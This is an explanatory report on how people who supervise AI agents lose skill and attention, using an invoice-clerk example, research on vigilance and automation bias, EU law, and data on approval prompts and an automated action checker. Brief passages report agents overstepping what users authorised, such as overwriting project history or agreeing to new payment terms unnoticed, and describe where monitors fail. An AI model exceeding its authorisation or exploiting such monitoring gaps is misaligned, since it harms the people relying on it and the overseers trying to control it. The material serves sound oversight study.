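# Training and Skill Maintenance for People Who Supervise AI Agents

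## What does supervising AI agents involve, and what must an operator be able to do?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account, with limited human direction. Unlike a basic chatbot, which produces one answer to one request, an agent plans, acts, takes in the result and acts again. Its actions can include deleting files or sending money to the wrong account. People who hand tasks to agents usually remain responsible for the outcome. The operator is the person who has that responsibility while one or more agents work. A hybrid workflow is a work process in which agents do some steps and people do, check or decide the others.

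Agents are useful because nobody has to spell out each step. This also means nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take or every way those actions might go wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it runs, because testing beforehand and checking the output afterwards will both miss errors.

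### An accounts clerk and five agents

Suppose an accounts clerk at a building-supplies firm used to process supplier invoices by hand and now supervises five agents. Two match each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note. Two more write to suppliers when a document is missing or figures don't match. The last compiles the matched invoices into a weekly payment run, which the clerk releases to the bank.

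The clerk's work now has four parts. The clerk approves or refuses single actions when an agent pauses for permission, for example to change a supplier's bank details. The clerk also monitors tasks as they run, and might notice that an agent has written to the same supplier four times since Monday. The clerk reviews finished work before releasing the payment run. Finally, when a supplier changes its invoice layout and the matching agents start rejecting good invoices, the clerk takes over and matches them by hand, with the same payment deadline.

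The clerk has different information in each of these activities. An approval request shows one action and little of its history. A finished payment run shows the result but not much of how the agents arrived at it. During monitoring, nothing tells the clerk where to look, and to take over, the clerk must still be able to do the job. The clerk also wants the invoices paid. Mitchell and colleagues count this double role, in which the same person uses the agent for their own goal and has to police it, among the main difficulties of supervising agents. The agents also generate plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. One consequence is approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval requests as they accumulate.

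Doing all this well takes domain skill, knowledge of the agent, skill at monitoring and skill at intervening. Domain skill lets the clerk recognise a duplicate invoice that has arrived under a new number. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example: a physician with long experience of a disease is better placed to know when a diagnostic system is wrong. Knowledge of the agent means having a sound mental model, which is a working idea of what the agent does, where it fails and why. The clerk might know, for example, that the matching agents compare totals and sometimes overlook the currency. Monitoring skill means knowing where to look and how often, and noticing when one's own attention has lapsed. Skill at intervening means choosing between holding one payment, pausing one agent and stopping all five, and knowing what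 work each choice will leave unfinished.

Military research gives this division some support, though it comes from a very different job. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) studied crews of the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system, who supervise software that tracks aircraft and missiles. They defined the crews' task as five abilities: understanding how the mission, the system and one's own role fit together; setting the system up; reading its data and cues; responding to them; and adapting when conditions change. They asked 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight known problems by how badly each could damage a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most damaging, with a median score of 8 out of 8. Accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought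 had a median score of 2.

Those scores are opinions, and the researchers did not test whether crews with a better understanding performed better. They also noticed that the air-defence technicians, who knew the system well, seemed more worried about uncritical acceptance than other soldiers, although the groups were too small to compare statistically. If that pattern is real, uncritical acceptance may have scored low partly because less expert operators do not see the danger.

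### Awareness and reliance

The clerk needs situation awareness while the agents run. Human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The clerk perceives that the matching agents have rejected forty invoices from one supplier. The clerk then understands that a new invoice layout caused the rejections and that the invoices themselves are fine. Finally, the clerk anticipates that the supplier will go unpaid on Friday and may hold back next week's deliveries.

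People can lose awareness at different levels, with different results. A speaker at a 2021 US National Academies workshop said people lose perception because they look less at a process once a machine runs it. Two habits follow, complacency and automation bias. A complacent operator checks an automated system less than its error rate warrants, and so does not notice when it fails. An operator with automation bias gives a system's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies, and so follows a recommendation without looking at the data behind it. When people lack understanding, the speaker said, they intervene wrongly or too late, or do nothing because they cannot tell what the machine is doing.

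People who have been watching a system instead of doing the task detect problems less well and take over more slowly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness operators lost also depended on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Their program was much simpler than a present-day agent, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any effect in an accounts office. If the mechanism also applies to agents, an operator who passively watches a dashboard may be poorly informed even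 when everything on it is accurate.

Operators with poor awareness may over-rely on agents, accepting output that is wrong, or under-rely on them, rejecting or redoing output that is right. A clerk who releases every payment run unread will look like an excellent supervisor as long as the agents make no mistakes, while a clerk who re-matches every invoice by hand will catch most errors but save the firm no time. Supervising well means objecting to the right invoices, so the approval rate and the number of objections are poor guides to how well someone supervises. Sterz and colleagues add that some inattention is reasonable, because it makes sense to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness.

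### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervisors of automation end up badly prepared. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who worked on the control of industrial processes, argued that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate as much as possible. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Broadly, they have to watch that the automatic system is working and step in when it is not.

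Operators need skill to step in. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Bainbridge thought that knowledge deteriorates in the same way. People retrieve most easily what they use often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it was right. They will not retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators who rely on their old skills, which their successors will never have had.

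Having to take over at once makes the job harder, because the operator has only minimal information to act on. An operator already in control has a mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions already taken, and this picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When an operator has to step in suddenly, something unusual has probably also gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation does.

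Bainbridge argued that these problems remain even if the operator only monitors and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong, because the supervisor's skills will have faded as well. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a firm installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator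 cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Together, these steps imply that automation removes the practice its supervisor will need when it fails. Bainbridge allowed an exception where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of experience in their normal work. The danger is therefore greatest with systems that rarely go wrong, and her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

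Bainbridge was writing about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and her points apply only partly to invoices. The clerk does not control a physical process, and a payment run can usually wait until tomorrow, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Bainbridge regarded automatic shutdown as the straightforward answer wherever it is simple and cheap, but it helps less once the money has left the account. Her points about memory and keeping track of the current situation apply better. After six months of approvals, the clerk may have forgotten how the firm treats part deliveries, and will not know offhand which of three hundred open invoices the agents have already queried.

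Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, and draw the strong conclusion that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. Bainbridge's reasoning gives good grounds to expect operators of AI agents to lose some skill, but how much they lose, and how fast, needs to be measured.

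### When is oversight effective?

Even a skilled, alert operator can't supervise effectively without operator agency, the real ability and authority to form a judgement, intervene and change the outcome. Agency also seems to affect how people see their own part in events. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are only perceptions, but they matter for training because someone who feels like a bystander has little reason to keep learning how the system works.

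Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can bring about a real change in the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither are what the authors call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. If the finance manager routinely releases every payment the clerk has put on hold, the clerk's hold button is a pseudo-option.
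- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to decide. This includes what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can boredom. The authors' example is a job overseeing driverless vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.
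- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A clerk whose bonus depends on how many invoices go out each week has a reason not to look too closely.

The paper leaves words such as "enough" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree. The paper also claims that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this account, a firm cannot make the clerk morally responsible for a bad payment merely by naming the clerk as the overseer. If the clerk could not have known about the error, or could not have stopped the payment, the moral responsibility lies elsewhere. The paper warns against reading this as a statement of legal liability, which varies between areas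 of law and between countries.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions, treating it as something that makes a person more likely to meet them. They think training could help with all four by keeping knowledge current, teaching people to notice sooner that they are losing attention, letting them rehearse interventions, and making clear what the job demands. They concede that research on training overseers has so far found inconsistent benefits. Training also cannot make up for a hold button that doesn't work, even if the clerk knows when to press it.

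*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a week-long research seminar in Germany, lists the same four conditions. It defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. It also proposes judging oversight by results, such as whether people detect wrong outputs and override them. Because Langer and Sterz worked on both documents, the second does not independently confirm the first, and neither is an experiment. The conditions are best used as a checklist for finding out why a particular arrangement fails. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses them in roughly this way. It links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and suggests that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely.

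### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Three of its articles concern operators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, softened the training duty and postponed the oversight duties.

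| Article | Who must act | What the duty is | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Since 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build and supply the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

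Article 4 used to require firms to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. It now calls for them to support the development of AI literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and experience and the context of use, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular.

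The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, is much more specific about what people assigned to oversight must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, this list covers knowledge and power in detail, touches on self-control only by mentioning automation bias, and omits intentions.

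Knowing about a bias is also not enough to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the awareness duty for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of that context, such as how many approvals an operator handles in an hour or whether anyone objects when a payment goes out late. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose competent, trained people with authority and to support them, but it does not define how much competence is enough or how often operators should renew their training.

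As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030.

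The clerk's agents may never come under these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the stand-alone high-risk fields. Matching a company's invoices does not obviously belong to any of them. If the agents are not high-risk, the clerk's employer must take some steps to support the clerk's AI literacy under Article 4, but the Act's requirements on competence, authority and the power to stop the system do not apply.

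## Why do dashboards and notifications fail to keep operators aware?

Software for supervising agents usually informs the operator through a dashboard, which shows the state of each agent, and notifications, which alert the operator when an agent needs a decision or sets off a warning. Even when both are accurate, the operator may have little idea of what is going on.

Suppose a supplier emails the accounts office to ask for payment within ten days instead of the usual thirty, and one of the clerk's agents agrees. The full exchange is in the agent's log, among thousands of other lines. The agent's daily summary lists it as "replied to supplier query". The dashboard shows a green light because the agent is running normally. No alert goes off, because nobody thought to write one about payment terms. The clerk finds out when an invoice turns up in the payment run almost three weeks early, or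 doesn't find out at all.

### More output than anyone can read

The clerk could have found the new terms in the log, but few operators have time to read one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers staff at the AI company that makes the Claude models and uses agents heavily in its own work. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything those agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week.

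The reading load varies widely between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long one person would need to read a week of their own agents' output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The finance figure, the closest to the clerk's job, is about 645,000 words.

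*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, explains that the researchers estimated reading time by counting output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces), converting each one to 0.75 words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. They also assumed a 40-hour week for every employee and added together the hours of agents working in parallel. Their figures are for reading all the output, which supervision doesn't normally require, since a clerk can skip the part of a log where an agent opens one file after another. Anthropic sells agents and has not published the underlying data. An ordinary accounts office probably has a much lower ratio of agent hours to human hours.

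Human attention had become the scarce resource at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing the agents themselves, or "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. Some of this work was building tools to make the agents' activity visible. People who cannot read the record of that activity need it condensed for them.

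### What summaries and status lights leave out

The agent that did the work often writes the summary too, so the same misjudgment can affect both. This makes the summary least reliable when the agent has made a mistake, which is when the operator most needs it. For example, an agent that handles a change in payment terms as a routine reply will probably list it as a routine reply in the summary.

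A summary can also make a bad action look reasonable. Anthropic built an automated checker that allows or blocks each action proposed by Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers hid the agent's messages from the checker so that a persuasive justification could not lead it to a bad decision. When the checker could see those messages and the results of the agent's tools, it performed worse on a test set of 52 actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The test set was small and the checker is a model, so the result doesn't show how easily summaries mislead people. But a clerk who reads "supplier confirmed the new account by phone" faces a similar problem, and can't avoid seeing the justification.

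Errors become harder to see when one agent summarises another's output. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews how an error can pass along a chain of agents and seem more authoritative each time an agent relays it. In one hypothetical case, an officer comes on watch and inherits an up-to-date picture from an AI system that has mixed its inferences with its observations, and the officer cannot tell them apart. Something similar could happen to the clerk if a matching agent guessed that a missing delivery note was a scanning fault, and the agent compiling the payment run then listed the invoice as "matched".

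Status lights have a different weakness. They show activity but not what it means. A green light shows that a process is running, but the agent may still be doing the wrong thing. Counts and progress bars are not much better. Richard and colleagues describe a military system that reorders its priorities. It might do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the display would look the same in both cases. Similarly, a count of forty rejected invoices doesn't show whether forty invoices are wrong or one supplier has changed its layout.

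### The arithmetic of alerts

Alerts are meant to save the operator from watching everything, but someone has to decide in advance what triggers them. The clerk's firm might choose changed bank details, payments above €10,000 and duplicate invoice numbers. An agent can still cause trouble in ways nobody listed, as with the payment terms. Anthropic's checker comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, and its engineers concede that their list of risky permissions will inevitably be incomplete.

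A checker that interprets actions more broadly can catch some unforeseen problems, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic found that its checker let through 17% of the 52 dangerous actions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

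If the firm set its alerts to go off at anything slightly unusual, most of them would be false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose the agents take 2,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful, and the alerts catch 90% of the harmful actions but also flag 5% of the harmless ones. The clerk would receive about 109 alerts a day, 9 for harmful actions and about 100 for harmless ones.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful actions that the alert catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

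*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The alert in the example classifies about 95% of all actions correctly, yet more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. If the clerk spends two minutes on each warning, checking them takes more than three and a half hours a day. Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes the share of false warnings, because there are only ten to catch. For half the warnings to be real, the firm would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

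Lowering the false-alarm rate usually means missing more real problems. Anthropic's checker first runs a fast filter tuned to err towards blocking, then does a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The table applies the checker's published error rates to the clerk's 2,000 actions, as if the firm used the checker to send alerts.

| Alert | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed per day |
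|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | about 109 | 1 in 12 | 1 |
| Fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | about 178 | 1 in 19 | 0.7 |
| Filter and review | 83% | 0.4% | about 16 | 1 in 2 | 1.7 |

Those error rates come from programming work, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not predict how an invoice checker would perform. The second stage cuts the alerts from an unmanageable number to about sixteen a day, but it also more than doubles the number of harmful actions that pass without any warning.

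### Alert fatigue and interruptions

People who receive many false or trivial alerts respond to them less often and less carefully, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which people received alarms while busy with another task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine, and most participants responded to roughly that share of them.

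Applying this laboratory result to the clerk is an extrapolation, but if the clerk also responded to 1 alert in 12 and could not quickly tell real ones from false ones, fewer than one of the nine real problems would get any attention on an average day. The alerts would flag 90% of harmful actions, but the clerk would respond to only about 7% or 8% of all harmful actions. Ignoring most alerts might feel sensible because each one is probably false, but whether it is depends on how the loss from a missed payment error compares with the two minutes it takes to check an alert.

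Agents also tend to present every request as equally urgent. Hochstein relays an Anthropic engineer's complaint that agents are like children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. He connects this to an older idea from research on human-machine teams, that good team members keep track of what their colleagues are doing and time their interruptions accordingly. The agents had no good model of what the engineer was working on, so they couldn't judge when to interrupt.

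Each interruption takes time to deal with and can also cause mistakes in the task it interrupts. The clerk has to leave that task, work out what the agent was doing and why it stopped, make a decision, and then find their place again. *Momentary interruptions can derail the train of thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reports an experiment in which people were interrupted at intervals while working through a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions of about three seconds roughly doubled the rate at which they lost their place. A clerk comparing an invoice with a purchase order line by line could similarly skip a line after clicking "approve" on something unrelated. The task in the experiment was artificial, so the result is better evidence that very short interruptions do harm than of how often they would do so in an office.

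A notification typically gives the operator a line of text and two buttons, though the agent's question may need a long answer. The plant operators Bainbridge described, by contrast, might come in early to prepare before taking over.

### Watching is different from doing

With fewer alerts, the operator has to find more problems by watching. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching goes back to Norman Mackworth's wartime research for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators were missing signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, occurred even though the signal was easy to see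 and the viewers knew exactly what to look for.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. The clerk's dashboard changes all the time, and the clerk does other work in between. On the other hand, an agent's harmful action is rarely as distinct as a double step on a dial. The comparison fits best where an operator watches reliable agents for long stretches with little else to do.

An alert operator can still lose track of what the agents are doing. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, people using the automated system took in the basic information about as well as people working by hand, but they understood less of what it meant. A dashboard mainly helps people take in information, so it may do little for the understanding that automation damages. Endsley and Kiris also list a change in feedback as a possible cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. A clerk who matches invoices by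 hand learns something from each mismatch, even without trying to. After agents take over the matching, the clerk gets that information only if somebody has decided to display it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. It ranked automated systems by how much of the work they did, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once a system moved from analysing information to choosing what to do, and AI agents both choose actions and carry them out.

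Applying this pattern to people who supervise AI agents is again an extrapolation, and some researchers doubt that it holds even in the complex workplaces it is meant to describe. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop principles by observing the real setting. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on the size of any effect in these experiments, but less of a reason to ignore its direction, since the experiment by Endsley and Kiris suggests why people who only watch would understand less.

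### Approving actions one at a time

Approval prompts seem to avoid this problem, since the agent stops and the operator has to decide on a specific action. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required users' approval before it ran a command or changed a file. That month, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a large test of how well people use such prompts.

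A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, or in 143 cases out of 1,053. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, or 937. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the checker had allowed. A person and the checker working together would therefore have caught 943, which is hardly better than the checker alone. (Whether to hand approvals over to such a checker is a question about how to design the operator's job.)

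The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, in which case part of it reflects differences between testers. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so rest breaks and shorter shifts would not fix most of the problem.

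The study has weaknesses that all matter for operators at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted database and little idea of which commands were normal. People protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic was also justifying its upcoming switch of most users from manual approval to the automated checker. It did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot distinguish people who read the prompt and misjudged it from people who approved everything. Finally, a dangerous shell command (an instruction typed straight to a computer's operating system) is harder to interpret than a request to change a supplier's bank details.

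Data from ordinary use points the same way but is weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but it could equally mean that most requests are fine. In the invoice example, where 10 actions in 2,000 are harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% of the actions. An approval rate is informative only when someone knows how many requests users should have refused, as was the case with the swapped prompt.

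By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably matters of preference, so they aren't evidence that people are good at spotting danger in a plan, but they show that the same users will read and object when they can answer the question. Users see only one plan, which describes what the agent intends to do in terms of their own goal, whereas each permission prompt shows a single command without most of its context and is soon followed by another.

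Many users had also stopped the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and nearly all of them had made it broad enough to cover practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If a firm relies on approval prompts, its operators may therefore see fewer of them than it thinks.

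### What better displays and experience can do

Some displays do help. Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. A transparent version of the clerk's dashboard would report "40 invoices rejected" along with the cause (one supplier's new invoice layout) and the consequence (a missed payment on Friday).

Richard and colleagues call the experimental evidence on such displays promising but incomplete. Transparency tends to improve situation awareness and performance, and helps people use automation more accurately. But some designs demand more mental effort, and the effects vary from task to task. Explanations can increase over-reliance if they are hard to follow or merely make the output seem more plausible. Most of this evidence concerns automation in general, so applying it to AI agents is a further extrapolation.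 It supports showing operators what events mean, but gives little reason to think that adding information to a screen will work by itself.

Displays could also be more selective about when they call for attention. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) designed a display for a person overseeing four delivery drones with eight readings each. The software estimates what the operator believes about all 32 readings. It updates its estimate for a reading when the operator looks at it, and otherwise leaves the estimate unchanged even as the real value changes. It then adds up the gaps between belief and reality, counting an error about whether a rotor is working 100 times as heavily as one about the distance to the target. Every highlight carries a fixed penalty because it draws attention away from something else. The software learns by trial and error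 to highlight a reading when correcting the operator's belief is worth the distraction.

In one simulated emergency, the software highlighted a rotor that had started working again, but not the dangerous wind that the operator had already seen. A simple alarm would have kept flashing about the wind. In other cases, the software failed to highlight something important. So far it has been tested only with simulated operators, who are assumed to know a reading as soon as they look at it. The design therefore addresses what operators perceive and leaves what they understand for later work.

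Experience might also compensate for a poor display. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they use it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% later on. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against rules that would require people to approve every action.

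That reading is plausible and welcome, since it would mean that experienced users stay engaged after they stop approving individual steps. The news site The Decoder, however, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit a rise from 5% to 9%. Part of the rise may also come from how the product works, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while those who have turned the requests off can only interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

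People often seem to interrupt agents to steer the work towards what they want, and a user who does this frequently could still miss most harmful actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to carry on alone. These figures don't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed. People may also step in less as the agent improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

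Agents sometimes ask the operator questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can alert operators to problems they would not have known where to look for. But an agent asks only if it registers that something is uncertain, and the agent that accepted the new payment terms did not.

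These patterns come almost entirely from software engineering, where people can test whether a program works by running it before they release it. Anthropic expects any move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. It says checking may take significant effort in finance. The clerk cannot test a payment by sending it, so the clerk has to know how to match an invoice to judge whether the agents have matched one correctly.

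## How do operators come to rely too much on agents and lose control of decisions?

A clerk who knows how to match an invoice can still approve a bad one. Suppose an invoice charges for 100 bags of cement, the delivery note shows 80, and the matching agent has marked the pair "matched". The clerk might release the payment without opening the delivery note, which is called complacency. Or the clerk might open the note, see the 80, and assume, because the agent is usually right, that the other 20 bags came on a second lorry. This is called automation bias. In both cases the firm pays for 20 bags it didn't receive.

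### What a run of successes does

Complacency often starts with a sensible decision about time. A clerk opens fifty delivery notes, finds nothing wrong and has other work waiting, so the next fifty get a quicker look. But a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent with an error rate of 1.5% still has about a 5% chance of getting 200 matches right in a row, and at 2,000 actions a day it would make about 30 errors.

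The clerk also sees only the errors found by checking. If 1% of the agent's output is wrong and the clerk checks one item in ten, the clerk will find about one error per thousand items. Unless the clerk remembers that only a hundred of those items were checked, the agent's error rate will seem to be 0.1%. Checking fewer items then makes the agent seem even more reliable, which looks like a reason to check even less.

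Even an operator who checks everything can develop automation bias. Each time the clerk questions a match and the agent turns out to be right, the clerk learns that such doubts are usually unfounded. That lesson is correct up to a point, but it becomes a bias when the clerk stops treating the delivery note as evidence and starts looking for reasons why it must be wrong. The operator may then act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission).

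Complacency and automation bias overlap. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that attention plays a central part in both, and that both affect experts as well as novices. Someone can look at a number in a document without taking it in, so a log of which documents the clerk opened would identify some complacency but could not show that the clerk had weighed their contents. The review also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings are discouraging, but they cover only the methods researchers had tried by then, mostly with simpler decision aids than today's agents.

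### Steady reliability and competing work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced complacency in the laboratory with a simulated flying task. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault, which participants were supposed to catch. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those with the variable one.

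The researchers also had people monitor the system with no other task. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. So the people who missed failures were capable of seeing them, but missed them when they had other work to do and no recent reason to check the automated system.

This seems to conflict with Mackworth's clock experiment, in which people with nothing else to do missed more and more signals. Task length may explain the difference, since Mackworth's observers watched for two hours and the 1993 sessions lasted half an hour. Operators could well face both problems, because other work can distract them from the agents on busy days and monotony can make them less attentive on quiet days.

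The 1993 result comes from simulated aviation and may not carry over to AI agents. Like the participants, the clerk has other work to do. But the participants watched gauges, where a fault is visible at a glance, while the clerk has to open documents and compare them. Failures also have to be fairly common in a laboratory session for researchers to count them, whereas a useful agent may go for days without a serious one. Both differences suggest that the clerk's task is harder, but we can't tell from a simulator study how large the effect would be in an accounts office. If the pattern does carry over, the clerk is most likely to miss the failures of an agent that performs at the same level every week.

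### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Two rates describe how well an operator tells correct outputs from wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts, and under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that the operator rejects.

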